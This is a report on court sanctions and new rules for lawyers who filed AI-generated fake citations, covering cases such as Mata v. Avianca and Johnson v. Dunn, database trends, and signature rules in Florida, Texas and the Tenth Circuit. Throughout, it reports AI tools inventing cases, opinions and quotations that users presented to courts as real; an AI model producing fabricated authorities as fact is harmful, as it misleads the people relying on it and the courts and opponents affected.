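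LoDuca signed on 1 March 2023, under penalty of perjury, after reading the document for flow and grammar. He trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, and did not ask him about the research.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not locate most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. In April Judge Castel, who had searched for the cases himself, ordered LoDuca to produce them. LoDuca got more time by writing that he was on vacation, but it was Schwartz who was away. He then signed an affidavit that Schwartz had prepared, attaching ChatGPT's versions of the opinions. Castel described the legal analysis in *Varghese* as gibberish, and another of the opinions cited itself as precedent. On 25 May, after Castel had threatened LoDuca with sanctions, Schwartz admitted using ChatGPT. But he wrote that it had "supplemented"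 his research, although it was the only source of his substantive arguments.

Castel found that LoDuca had acted in bad faith by signing the March brief without any inquiry, by swearing to an affidavit he knew nothing about and by lying about the vacation. Schwartz's poor research alone would only have been unreasonable, but Castel found bad faith in what he did afterward. In April Schwartz had strong reason to think that *Varghese* did not exist, yet he avoided confirming it and kept quiet, and he later gave the court conflicting accounts. The original brief therefore counted more heavily against LoDuca, who signed it, than against Schwartz, who wrote it.

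The two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 between them and write to Mata and to each judge whose name ChatGPT had put on a fake opinion. Castel took into account their remorse, their clean records, the publicity and the training the firm had arranged. He also wrote that if they had admitted the truth in March or April, "the record now would look quite different". Given the Second Circuit's standard, an early confession might have spared Schwartz a Rule 11 sanction.

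### From fines to removal

Two years later, in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines were not working. Lawyers from the large firm Butler Snow were defending a former head of the state's prisons against a prisoner's lawsuit, and one of them added citations from ChatGPT to two motions without checking them. The lawyers admitted the error and apologised. Because the motions concerned discovery, Judge Anna Manasco relied on her inherent power, and she found the conduct serious enough to amount to bad faith.

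Judge Manasco imposed no fine, reasoning that if fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers, she would have had fewer earlier cases to cite. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the Alabama State Bar. She also ordered them to give her decision to their clients, and to the opposing lawyers and judges in all their other pending cases. That last order would probably hurt a busy litigator far more than a $5,000 fine.

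Financial penalties have also grown. Fortune (2026) describes a federal case in Oregon, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, in which two lawyers submitted 23 fabricated citations and eight invented quotations. The court dismissed the case, and the fines and legal fees came to $110,204.38. According to Vaquill AI, the judge called the attempted repair a coverup because somebody had deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law they had supposedly supported.

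In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, a Tennessee case, for more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations. When the judges ordered them to explain how they had prepared and checked their briefs, the lawyers refused and attacked the order. The court also made them pay the other side's legal fees for the appeal.

Weeks later, the same court removed the lawyer in *Farris* over his CoCounsel brief and warned that the risk of errors remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". The UNC Law Library cites *Farris* alongside a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that leading legal research tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of tests. The tests used older versions of the tools, so current rates may well be lower.

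Vaquill AI downloaded the 587 American entries in Charlotin's database that involve a lawyer and found that only 117 name the tool used. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or a related model, and between 30 and 40 name a product sold to lawyers. These counts can't be converted into error rates without knowing how many lawyers use each tool, but a firm that bans only ChatGPT is still exposed to invented authorities from other tools, including those made for lawyers.

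These well-known cases are not typical. Only 158 of the 587 entries include a dollar figure, and only 69 of those reach $5,000, the sum in *Mata*. Some courts have imposed no sanction. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes one that instead told attorneys to review AI work scrupulously. It also describes a Seventh Circuit panel whose majority was lenient about a bankruptcy brief, although the dissenting judge complained of "an astonishing number of erroneous and even hallucinated citations". The heaviest penalties have risen since 2023, but the $3,000 median covers all years together, so it can't show whether the typical penalty has risen too.

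### When the regulator steps in

A fine alone does not stop a lawyer from practising, and some judges now also refer the matter to the regulator. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that in August 2026 a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings. The court fined the lawyer and referred the lawyer to the bar.

Much of the discipline so far has involved dishonesty. In Ontario, a tribunal suspended a lawyer who had lied about using ChatGPT, perhaps the first Canadian suspension connected with AI use (Mach, 2026, *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer's license after finding she lied*).

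A lawyer suspended by one body may also be suspended by others, a practice known as reciprocal discipline. After the Ninth Circuit suspended the lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche* for six months, one of them asked the Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the Justice Department, to set aside its own immediate suspension. He argued that he posed no undue risk to the public and that a disclosure or verification requirement would be enough. Judge Mullane (2026), writing for the Board in *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi*, suspended him for six months from the same date. The order covers the Board, the immigration courts and the Department of Homeland Security, which together handle much of an immigration lawyer's work.

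The Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer on 24 November 2026, in what appears to be the most severe discipline of late that year. An indefinitely suspended lawyer in Ohio must wait at least two years before applying to return. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes the case.

In 2025, a lawyer representing a security company in a lawsuit against the city of Cleveland filed a brief citing four cases that did not exist. A federal judge told her to produce them or explain why she couldn't. She sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include the four cases. At a contempt hearing, she offered three other decisions with similar names, and she did not admit using AI until the judge asked. He fined her $7,500 and found that she had misrepresented seven real cases. She agreed to pay $250 a month but had paid nothing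 by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026.

The Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer for more than her four fake citations (Kasler, 2026, *Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspends lawyer for citing fake cases*). The Cleveland bar association had complained about five client matters, one of which had already ended in a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her. A lawyer with an otherwise clean record who filed the same citations and admitted it in the first week would be very unlikely to receive this penalty.

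### What raises or lowers the penalty

Judges often consider how the lawyer behaved once someone raised the problem. *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* (Belanger, 2025) reviewed 23 cases in which courts had sanctioned lawyers over AI errors. In many of them, judges noted that admitting the AI use was the simplest way to avoid or reduce a sanction. According to Vaquill AI, the appeal judges in *Fletcher* wrote that they would probably have imposed a lighter sanction if the lawyer had "accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming", and the Ninth Circuit made a similar remark in *LNU*.

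| Case | What the lawyers did when the errors came to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. Crabill* (Colorado, 2023) | Found the problem before the hearing, said nothing, then falsely blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served and the rest on probation |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* (Alabama, 2025) | Admitted the error and apologised | Reprimand, removal from the case and referral to the bar; no fine |
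| *LeTennier* (New York) | Went on citing fake cases after a warning and showed no remorse | $5,000 for the invented citations |
| *Fletcher* (Fifth Circuit, 2026) | Was not forthcoming about what had happened | $2,500 |
| *LNU* (Ninth Circuit, 2026) | Filed a motion to correct the brief without disclosing the AI use or apologising | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court |

Candour does not reliably bring leniency. The lawyers in *Johnson* confessed and were still removed from the case, while the lawyer in *LeTennier* persisted and paid $5,000. Judges differ, and so do their powers. The statements in *Fletcher* and *LNU* are still better evidence than the pattern across cases, because they come from the people who set the penalties.

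Repeating the mistake makes the consequences worse. In *LeTennier*, the papers contained 23 fake citations, many of which the lawyer filed after hearing about the problem, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. In September 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts found fictitious or inaccurate citations in three filings by a California lawyer. The judge barred him from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay the other side up to $10,000 in costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

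Harm to other people also matters, partly because courts base awards of legal fees on what the fake citations cost the opponent. In *Mata*, Castel listed the opponent's wasted time and money, the time taken from other litigants' cases, the real arguments a client may lose and the damage to judges whose names appear on fake opinions. Sometimes the client suffers most. Fortune reports that the Alabama Supreme Court dismissed an appeal because of a lawyer's fake citations and barred the lawyer from filing there again without another lawyer's signature. In the Cleveland case, the federal judge refused to hold the client in contempt.

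Excuses rarely help. Schwartz blamed a limited research subscription and his ignorance of how ChatGPT worked. Castel accepted that he was remorseful, but not his claim that he still couldn't imagine, even after the court's orders, that ChatGPT had made the cases up. The lawyer in *LeTennier* told the judges that 90% of the citations were accurate, but this did not persuade them. At that rate, a filing with twenty citations would contain two false ones that a judge might rely on.

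Courts are usually more lenient with people who represent themselves. New York state judges dealt with false AI material in at least 13 cases over about a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). Six of those cases involved self-represented litigants, and the judges did not impose large fines on them.

### Are the cases rising or falling?

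Charlotin's database is the main evidence on whether any of this is working, but it lists only errors that judges wrote about, and most of its American entries concern people who represented themselves. It counts warnings as well as fines. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, which Charlotin describes as a judgment call.

The entries contain small mistakes. When Stanford CIS (2025), a research centre at Stanford Law School, downloaded 117 American entries listed as involving lawyers and their staff, it discarded one duplicate and two entries that concerned self-represented people.

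Two recent accounts of the database seem to contradict each other. Vaquill AI counted American decisions involving lawyers and found 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by 10 October. But *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), an ABA Journal profile of Charlotin published on 23 November, reports a decline during 2026. The database then held 2,334 cases, including 462 from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 so far from the fourth.

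Vaquill's and Charlotin's figures can both be right. Vaquill's compare whole years for American lawyers, while Charlotin's compare quarters within 2026 for everyone worldwide. The steepest growth came in 2025, and Charlotin said in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* that the list still seemed to be growing exponentially that autumn. So 2026 began at a high level and has drifted down, and a year of slow decline from a peak can have a higher total than the year of the climb. The four 2026 figures add up to 1,390 of the 2,334 decisions, which leaves 944 for all earlier years combined.

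The decline is probably smaller than it looks, because decisions reach the database late. It held 806 cases in mid-January 2026 but now has 944 from before 2026, so Charlotin must have added about 140 older ones since. In the spring he told Scientific American that the flow had levelled off at around 350 to 400 decisions a quarter, but his first-quarter count is now 462. The third-quarter count will probably rise too, and the fourth quarter was not much more than half over when the profile appeared. Decisions also lag behind filings, so a drop in rulings may reflect what lawyers were doing months earlier. The Cleveland lawyer, for example, filed her brief in the spring of 2025, and the judge fined her in October.

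Published quarterly figures don't separate lawyers from self-represented people, which means that the decline among American lawyers in particular remains unproven.

Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. *A Typology of Typos*, a study by the legal scholar Benjamin Sobel and two co-authors, partly supports him. They searched millions of filings from 2015 to 2025 for case citations that lead nowhere and found no spike, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). One reason they give is that people have always been bad at citation. If ordinary typing errors already produce large numbers of dead references, a few thousand invented ones might not cause a visible spike, so the study can't show that inventions are rare.

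### Do sanctions deter?

Bryan Garner, who edits *Black's Law Dictionary*, argues in *Bryan Garner on Words* that personal penalties work because a lawyer who has paid one is unlikely to treat citation-checking as optional again, especially if the penalty comes with damage to reputation that no insurance covers. This is plausible for the lawyer who pays, but there are exceptions, such as the lawyer in *LeTennier* and another whom Scientific American mentions, who continued to file hallucinated material after a warning and received a sanction for it.

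Garner's point covers lawyers who have already been sanctioned. Rule 11 also aims to deter everyone else, and its early record there is poor. Liu and colleagues found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and the number rose each year despite predictions that sanctions would deter careless lawyers. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit complained that the problem "shows no sign of abating", after years of news stories, training courses and warnings from judges. The think tank AEI notes that in April even Sullivan & Cromwell, one of New York's most prestigious firms, had to apologise to a bankruptcy judge for a filing full of AI errors.

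Fines alone give lawyers a weak reason to check. Suppose the bakery is paying a flat fee, and proper checking would take the lead lawyer three hours, worth $1,200 at $400 an hour. Against the median payment of $3,000, skipping the check saves money unless the chance of a fine is above 40%. The real chance is surely much lower, since the draft has to contain an error and somebody has to notice it. Few lawyers decide this way, and most would dread a public reprimand far more than the fine. But the weak financial incentive helps to explain why Manasco chose a penalty that the lawyers' other clients and judges would hear about.

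Rising counts of invented authorities don't prove that sanctions failed, because lawyers' use of AI grew quickly over the same years. If the number of AI-assisted briefs tripled while the number of fakes doubled, the average AI-assisted brief contained fewer fakes. Nobody has a reliable count of those briefs, so the rate is unknown.

The recent decline doesn't prove that sanctions worked either. Charlotin attributes it mainly to better AI models and tools, and told Robert that hallucinations are "mostly a technical issue". Heavier penalties began in the second half of 2025, shortly before the decline, so the timing fits his explanation and deterrence equally well.

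Comparing lawyers with self-represented litigants could help distinguish between these explanations. Self-represented litigants can use the same improved chatbots, but they rarely face large fines and have no licence to lose. If their cases have fallen as steeply as lawyers', better models are the likelier cause. If the fall is mostly among lawyers, fear of sanctions becomes more plausible, although better training at law firms would produce the same pattern. The database records who filed each document, so anyone could make this comparison once the late decisions for 2026 are in.

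## Do courts need new rules on what a signature certifies?

Judges have punished lawyers for invented authorities mainly under rules older than ChatGPT. Under Rule 11, signers certify that existing law supports their legal arguments, to the best of their knowledge and after a reasonable inquiry. The rule doesn't mention citations, which leaves a small gap. Suppose two real decisions support the bakery's argument about the three-year limit, and the brief cites the invented *Harlow Bakeries* as a third. The lead lawyer could say the certification was true because existing law does support the argument. A judge would probably still find a way to punish the invention, but the lawyer's reading of the rule would have some merit.

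Some judges have tried to fill the gap with standing orders, which set requirements for every case a judge hears. In 2026, courts with wider authority began to change the signature rules.

### Florida, Texas and the Tenth Circuit

People who signed filings in Florida's state courts already represented that they had read the document, that they weren't filing it for delay, and that there were good grounds for it to the best of their knowledge, information and belief. On 28 May 2026 the Supreme Court of Florida, in *In re Amendments to Florida Rule 2.515* (2026), added a promise that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", effective 15 June. The new promise isn't limited to the signer's knowledge and belief, because those words appear only in the item on good grounds. A judge who finds it broken may, after notice and a chance to be heard, reprimand the signer, strike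 the document, award costs and legal fees, hold the signer in contempt or dismiss the case. The rule doesn't mention AI, so it also covers a citation that a lawyer typed from memory.

Four weeks later, the Supreme Court of Texas proposed rewriting the state's own signature rule in its *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026). Signers would represent that they had reviewed the filing and "verified its accuracy", including that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. They would also represent that the filing isn't groundless or brought in bad faith or to harass anyone, and only this second promise is limited to the best of their knowledge after reasonable inquiry. The matching rule for Texas appeals also covers citations to the trial record. The court took comments until 1 September and expected the amendments to take effect on 1 October,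 but reserved the right to change the wording first.

The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado and five nearby states, adopted its rule on 20 November 2026, to take effect on 1 January 2027. Henderson's *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (2026) describes it as the first such rule in a federal appeals court. Lawyers and self-represented litigants must certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation. According to РАПСИ's *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), a Russian legal news agency's report relaying Reuters, filers must also confirm that the decisions they cite support their arguments, so the rule covers misstated authorities as well as fabricated ones.

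РАПСИ reports that the Tenth Circuit can sanction the lawyer who signed, the client, or both, whereas under Rule 11 courts cannot fine clients for their lawyers' legal arguments. The Tenth Circuit's judges may refuse to consider the affected argument, strike the document, dismiss the appeal or uphold the decision under appeal. They may also impose fines and order payment of the other side's legal fees.

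### A careful lawyer and a false quotation

The differences in wording matter mainly to a lawyer who checks the work and is still wrong, because a lawyer who checks nothing breaks all of these rules.

Suppose the bakery's AI tool quotes a sentence from a real decision, and the lead lawyer finds the same sentence in a reputable legal database. But the sentence comes from the database editors' summary, and a fault has placed it in the text of the opinion. The AI tool drew on the same database, so the lawyer's check repeated the error. The landlord's lawyers read the court's own copy and find that the judges never wrote the sentence.

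The lead lawyer has almost certainly not breached Rule 11. The certification covers only what the lawyer knew and believed after a reasonable inquiry, and most judges would consider a search of a standard database reasonable.

In Florida, the lawyer is probably in breach, because care makes no difference to whether an authority is "accurately cited". The lawyer could argue that the citation is accurate because the decision exists and its name, volume and page are correct, even though the quotation isn't. That is a fair reading of the words, but a judge might well reject it because it would leave false quotations outside a rule the court adopted to keep AI errors out of filings. The lawyer's better protection is that the judge "may" impose sanctions but doesn't have to.

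In Texas, the answer depends on what "verified" means. In one ordinary sense, it means confirming that a quotation is genuine, which is impossible when the quotation is false, so the lawyer broke the promise. In another, it means carrying out a check, which the lawyer did. The word "fabricated" also helps the lawyer, because it suggests that someone or something made the sentence up, whereas this one came from a publishing error. Even if the lawyer broke the promise, the judge would have to presume good faith and keep any sanction proportionate.

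The Tenth Circuit lawyer certifies that a human did the checking. That statement is true, but if the judges read it as a guarantee that the quotation is accurate, the lawyer is in breach. Neither Henderson nor RAPSI mentions a "best of knowledge" limit that would protect the lawyer.

| | Rule 11 | Florida | Texas (June 2026 proposal) | Tenth Circuit (as reported) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about authorities | Legal arguments rest on existing law, or on a serious case for changing it | Authorities exist and are accurately cited | Signer verified accuracy, and nothing is fabricated | A human verified authorities and quotations |
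| Limited to best of knowledge | Yes | No | No | No limit reported |
| Depends on AI use | No | No | No | Yes, in Henderson's account |
| Careful lawyer in breach | No | Probably | Arguable | Probably not |

Shawnee County District Court, a trial court in Kansas, has avoided this uncertainty by specifying how filers must check AI-generated material. Its rule, *DCR 3.125 Pleadings Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, requires them to use "print reporters, traditional legal databases, or other reliable means". The lead lawyer used a traditional legal database and so met this requirement.

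### The case against new rules

The Fifth Circuit considered a rule of this kind in 2023 and then abandoned it. Its proposed Rule 32.3 would have changed the certificate that accompanies each brief. According to The Texas Lawbook, a legal news outlet, lawyers would have had to choose one of two boxes. One stated that nobody had used generative AI to draft the document. The other stated that somebody had, and that all generated text, including citations and legal analysis, had been "reviewed for accuracy and approved by a human". The court could have struck the document and sanctioned the signer for a material misrepresentation.

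More than a dozen lawyers and a federal judge in Texas objected to the Fifth Circuit's AI rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit AI Rule Criticized as Unnecessary, Ambiguous* (2024). David Coale, who leads the appeals practice at a Dallas law firm, made the fullest argument against it in an article for The Texas Lawbook.

Coale argued that the rule was largely redundant. Rule 11 and the conduct rules already forbid citing fake law, and in *Mata* the opposing lawyers and the judge had found the fakes with ordinary research databases. The proposed rule also covered inaccurate legal analysis of real cases, but courts deal with bad analysis every day by ruling against the party who relies on it.

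Coale also found it unclear what the rule covered. Westlaw suggests extra search terms and Bing summarises search results, and either might count as generative AI. It isn't obvious whether a lawyer uses AI to draft by reading a program's proposed sentence and rejecting it, or by pasting it in and rewriting all but a few words. Software that claims to detect AI writing is unreliable, so a judge would have trouble deciding whether a lawyer had used AI.

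If such a vague certificate carried a penalty, lawyers would fight over it instead of the case. Coale's example was *Jones v. Bain Capital Private Equity*, a Tennessee lawsuit in which one side accused the other of misusing the double-spacing setting in a word processor. The judge told them to find something else to do. A dispute over AI use would be much harder to resolve than one over double-spacing, which anyone can measure with a ruler.

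Several commenters added that the rule would discourage lawyers from using AI where it helps. Coale pointed out that lawyers now rely on AI within Westlaw and Lexis to check citations, and argued that manual checking is inaccurate and expensive. On that view, requiring human verification could lead nervous lawyers to avoid a tool that makes fewer mistakes than manual checking.

In 2024 the Fifth Circuit decided not to adopt the proposed rule "at this time". In its notice, *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, the court told lawyers that existing rules already required them to check their filings carefully, and warned that "I used AI" would not excuse an otherwise punishable offence. The notice cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 6(b)(1)(B) for lawyers' duties, but Rule 6 covers bankruptcy appeals, and the court almost certainly meant Rule 46(b)(1)(B), on lawyers' misconduct. The error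 is harmless, but a Florida lawyer who made it in a brief would have broken the literal terms of Rule 2.515.

A rule that doesn't mention AI therefore still risks side litigation. The parties no longer need to argue over who used which tool, but they can argue over every wrong page number. The Texas drafters seem to have anticipated this. Their official comment excludes disputes about the interpretation or persuasive force of real authorities, and before striking a filing or dismissing a case, a judge must either try lighter sanctions or explain in writing why they wouldn't be enough. Florida's rule has neither safeguard. Neither state's text gives the signer anything like Rule 11's 21-day grace period.

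### What a new rule can add

Whether new rules are redundant depends on which old rule they would replace. The objection that they are redundant has some force in the Fifth Circuit, which fined the lawyer in *Fletcher* in 2026 without any special AI rule, and in the Tenth Circuit. In *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), the Tenth Circuit rejected a self-represented woman's appeal on its merits and held in the alternative that it would dismiss the appeal as a sanction for her misuse of generative AI. The court could therefore already end an appeal over AI errors without the new rule. Its clerk, Chris Wolpert, didn't dispute that lawyers already had to check their filings, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian report that also relays Reuters. Wolpert's reason for the rule was that people kept failing to do so.

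The objection is much weaker in Texas state courts. Under the text the proposal would replace, a groundless filing violates Rule 13 only if the signer also brought it in bad faith or to harass someone. A lawyer who sincerely believed *Harlow Bakeries* was real and never looked it up has done neither. The proposed verification promise would change the law by making that carelessness a violation.

New wording can also remove doubt about a court's powers. The Texas court said it wrote sanctions into the appellate rule to avoid uncertainty over whether appeals judges could impose them in this setting. Florida's commentary gives a similar reason. Local courts there had attached sanctions to their AI orders, and the justices didn't want anyone to think the power to impose them had ended with those orders.

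Florida's main aim was uniformity. Several of the state's regional trial courts, called judicial circuits, had adopted different requirements for disclosing AI use and certifying accuracy. In an accompanying order, the Chief Justice called the result a "patchwork" and forbade courts to impose such requirements by any means, though they may still warn people about AI and the penalties for inaccurate filings. The order doesn't bind federal courts, so if the bakery were in Jacksonville, its lawyers would face one uniform rule in state court and whatever the assigned judge required in federal court. Federal courts in Texas also have their own AI rules. Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* describes one court's plan to revise its rule after a rise in filings that nobody had properly verified. It also reports that another court had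 adopted a similar rule, which requires lawyers to certify any AI use on a brief's first page.

For people without lawyers, who account for most of the American entries in Charlotin's database, a new rule would be useful mostly as clear notice. They are bound by Rule 11 but not by professional conduct rules, and a tenant using a chatbot may not realize that "warranted by existing law" means looking up each case. "Exist and are accurately cited" makes that clearer. But if the law attaches this promise to every signature, people can easily make it without noticing. The Fifth Circuit's tick-box had faults, but it would have put the requirement in front of the signer. An unqualified promise is also hard on people who can't pay for the databases that carry official page numbers.

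### Disclosure or accuracy?

The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* requires every filing in that judge's cases to include a certificate stating whether anyone used generative AI to prepare it. Everyone who helped draft the filing must sign. If AI was used, each signer must also certify that a person checked any AI-drafted language for accuracy, "even if later edited by a human", and that the citations refer to real authorities. In the bakery's case, both the junior lawyer and the lead lawyer would have had to sign, which might have prompted them to ask each other who had checked the citations.

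Orders of this kind vary a good deal. Yeary (2026), on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, lists several, including a Pennsylvania magistrate judge's order that parties certify they have checked any AI-generated portion of a filing. The Kansas court in Shawnee County requires both verification and a notice on the first page. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, covers a case about a requirement worded like the Colorado judge's, in which the constitutional objection that such orders force people to speak has so far been unsuccessful. Courts have long required lawyers to include certain statements in briefs, such as the word count.

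Disclosing AI use shows a judge where errors may be. It would also help researchers, since few of the American entries that Vaquill AI studied name the tool involved. But disclosure becomes less useful as more lawyers use AI, because a statement on nearly every brief can't help a judge choose which to check. A lawyer at a firm that bans AI, like the one in *LNU*, might also certify wrongly but in good faith that nobody had used it. And a lawyer who discloses AI use and checks every citation may attract more suspicion than one who misquotes a case without using AI.

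Other courts do not require disclosure but do require lawyers who use AI to verify its output. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals does this in *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, and one possible penalty is loss of the affected argument. The court defines generative AI as AI that generates "content or data in response to a prompt or query". Read literally, that could include the search suggestions that worried Coale. This matters less than it would under a disclosure rule, because a lawyer who verifies everything never needs to know whether the definition applies.

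In Connecticut, a committee also proposed a rule in April 2026 that would expose lawyers and self-represented litigants to case-ending sanctions, according to Sawicki (2026), in *Conn. Court Rule Would Make Lawyers Verify All AI Citations*. By late June the state's judges had adopted a requirement that filers independently verify all citations, legal authorities and evidence that generative AI produces, as Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reported. Florida's new promise is narrower because it concerns only legal authorities. Pennsylvania is still considering a rule. *PA courts weigh AI verification rules for filers* (Couloumbis, 2026) describes a proposal from a committee that advises the state's Supreme Court on AI. In New York, the Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts (2026) has published a model rule on court papers, with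 the results of a nationwide study of such rules.

Rules that apply only to AI use don't cover a lawyer who carelessly misquotes a source without using AI. The landlord loses as much time to a false quotation whether a person or an AI wrote it. Florida's approach, which requires a promise about the citations themselves, therefore seems better, provided it protects people who checked properly.

### Amending Rule 11

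The day after Florida changed its rule, Patricia Barksdale, a federal magistrate judge in Jacksonville, asked the federal judiciary's rules committee to add a fifth item to the list of things a signer certifies under Rule 11(b) (her email says 11(a)). Under her proposal, in *Rules Suggestion* (Barksdale, 2026), signers would also certify that "the legal authorities exist and are accurately cited". She hoped to head off more standing orders from judges who see a gap in the rule, and noted that her own district already had two.

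The new words are nearly identical to Florida's but would have a different effect, because a person certifies everything on Rule 11's list only to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. The lead lawyer who trusted the faulty database would be safe. The lawyer who cited *Harlow Bakeries* alongside two genuine decisions could no longer claim that the certification was true, unless a reasonable inquiry had failed to expose the fake.

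The amendment would not solve other problems. Judges in the Second Circuit would still need to find bad faith before imposing sanctions without a motion from the opponent, because Barksdale didn't propose changing the part of Rule 11 that deals with sanctions. A fifth item also wouldn't cancel existing standing orders. Florida's Supreme Court needed a separate order to do that for its own courts.

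The Advisory Committee on Civil Rules, which considers such suggestions first, had a public meeting scheduled for 21 October 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Court Rules Overhaul*. Even if its members supported the idea, a change is years away. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana's *Proposed Rules Amendments Published for Public Comment Until Feb. 15, 2027* (2026) does not list an amendment to Rule 11 of the civil rules. The Rule 11 it does list is the criminal rule on pleas. If the committee published Barksdale's amendment in August 2027, it would take effect in December 2029 after the usual comments and approvals.

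The wider federal effort on AI rules is also struggling. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are close to shelving their prominent project, partly because of the burden on litigators and the difficulty of defining AI. Barksdale's sentence avoids the definition problem because it doesn't mention AI.

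## When several people handled the draft, which of them is held responsible?

Three lawyers at the bakery's law firm were connected to the brief: the junior lawyer who produced it with AI, the lead lawyer who signed it, and the partner who never opened it. Judges ask what each person should have done and rarely excuse everyone except the one most at fault, so several people can be in breach over the same invented case. How judges divide the penalty varies widely.

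### Passing on an AI draft

In *Lacey v. State Farm* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2025), two law firms jointly represented a woman suing her insurer. A lawyer at one firm, Ellis George, used several AI tools to write an outline for a ten-page brief and sent the outline to the other firm, K&L Gates, whose lawyers worked it into the brief. They didn't know AI had produced the outline and didn't ask. Nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing.

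The brief went to Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge whom the court had appointed as special master to handle disputes over evidence. About nine of its 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases didn't exist. Wilner emailed that he couldn't confirm two of the authorities. K&L Gates sent a revised brief the same day, without those two but with about half a dozen other AI errors. In the covering email, the firm thanked him for catching the mistakes and did not mention AI.

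Wilner blamed both firms. The Ellis George lawyer had put his colleagues "in harm's way" by not disclosing where the research came from. K&L Gates had failed to check the research and then, perhaps worst of all in Wilner's view, had wasted a clear warning. He ordered the firms to pay the insurer $31,100, most of it to cover his own fees, and made each firm liable for the whole sum. He sanctioned no individual lawyer, because they had all confessed fully and he regarded the episode as "a collective debacle".

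So a lawyer who gives a colleague AI research without saying it came from AI shares the blame for what the colleague files. If the junior lawyer at the bakery's firm had written "AI draft, citations unchecked" on the first page, the lead lawyer would have had a much harder time explaining why they signed it.

### Signing without reading

In *Wadsworth v. Walmart Inc.* (2025), a federal case in Wyoming, a family sued over a fire. Rudwin Ayala, a lawyer at Morgan & Morgan, drafted requests to limit the evidence at trial, uploaded them to the firm's own AI platform and asked it to add case law. Eight of the nine cases in the filing did not exist. His supervisor, Michael Morgan, had suggested one argument but never saw the finished text, and Taly Goody, a lawyer from another firm, had no part in the drafting. The filing carried all three lawyers' electronic signatures.

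Judge Kelly Rankin held that all three had broken Rule 11. He relied on *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), in which the Supreme Court held that signers can't delegate their duty under the rule. Rankin thought the case might have been closer if Morgan or Goody had made some inquiry, but trusting an experienced colleague could not excuse making none. He added that even a glance might have raised doubts, since the fake citations lacked page references and gave only a year where lawyers normally give a full date.

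Rankin fined Ayala $3,000 and removed him from the case. He fined Morgan and Goody $1,000 each because they had not done the drafting.

Other judges have penalized the signers more than the drafter. *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSPOT.COM Inc* (Kearney, 2026) describes a California case, *N.Z. v. Fenix*, in which the judge fined the drafting lawyer $3,000 for not disclosing her use of ChatGPT and imposed a $10,000 sanction on the signing side. The signing firm normally checked sections that other firms had written, but skipped this one because it knew the drafter well. According to *When AI gets lawyers in trouble* (Ham, 2026), the $10,000 sanction covered both the firm, Hagens Berman, and one of its lawyers.

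There are reasons to hold either the drafter or the signer responsible, since the drafter knows where the text came from and the signer is the last person who can stop it. But signers usually decide whether anyone checks the draft, so penalizing them more heavily seems more likely to change what firms do.

### Local counsel

A lawyer who isn't admitted to a particular American court can ask to appear there for a single case, usually with a locally admitted lawyer as sponsor. The sponsor, known as local counsel, often sees the papers only shortly before a deadline. Goody was local counsel in *Wadsworth*.

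In *Lifetime Well*, a trademark dispute in Philadelphia, the New York lawyer Yen-Yi Anderson represented an online retailer. Her local counsel, Jeffrey Goldin, signed and filed her motion without reading any of the cases in it. At least eight citations were faulty. "Local counsel is not a rubber stamp," Judge Kearney wrote, and he found that both lawyers had broken Rule 11. He didn't fine Goldin, who had accepted responsibility and taken a course on AI. Goldin had also arranged for Anderson's firm to send him future filings at least 48 hours before the deadline, with every authority cited.

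Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a similar result from Delaware. A federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

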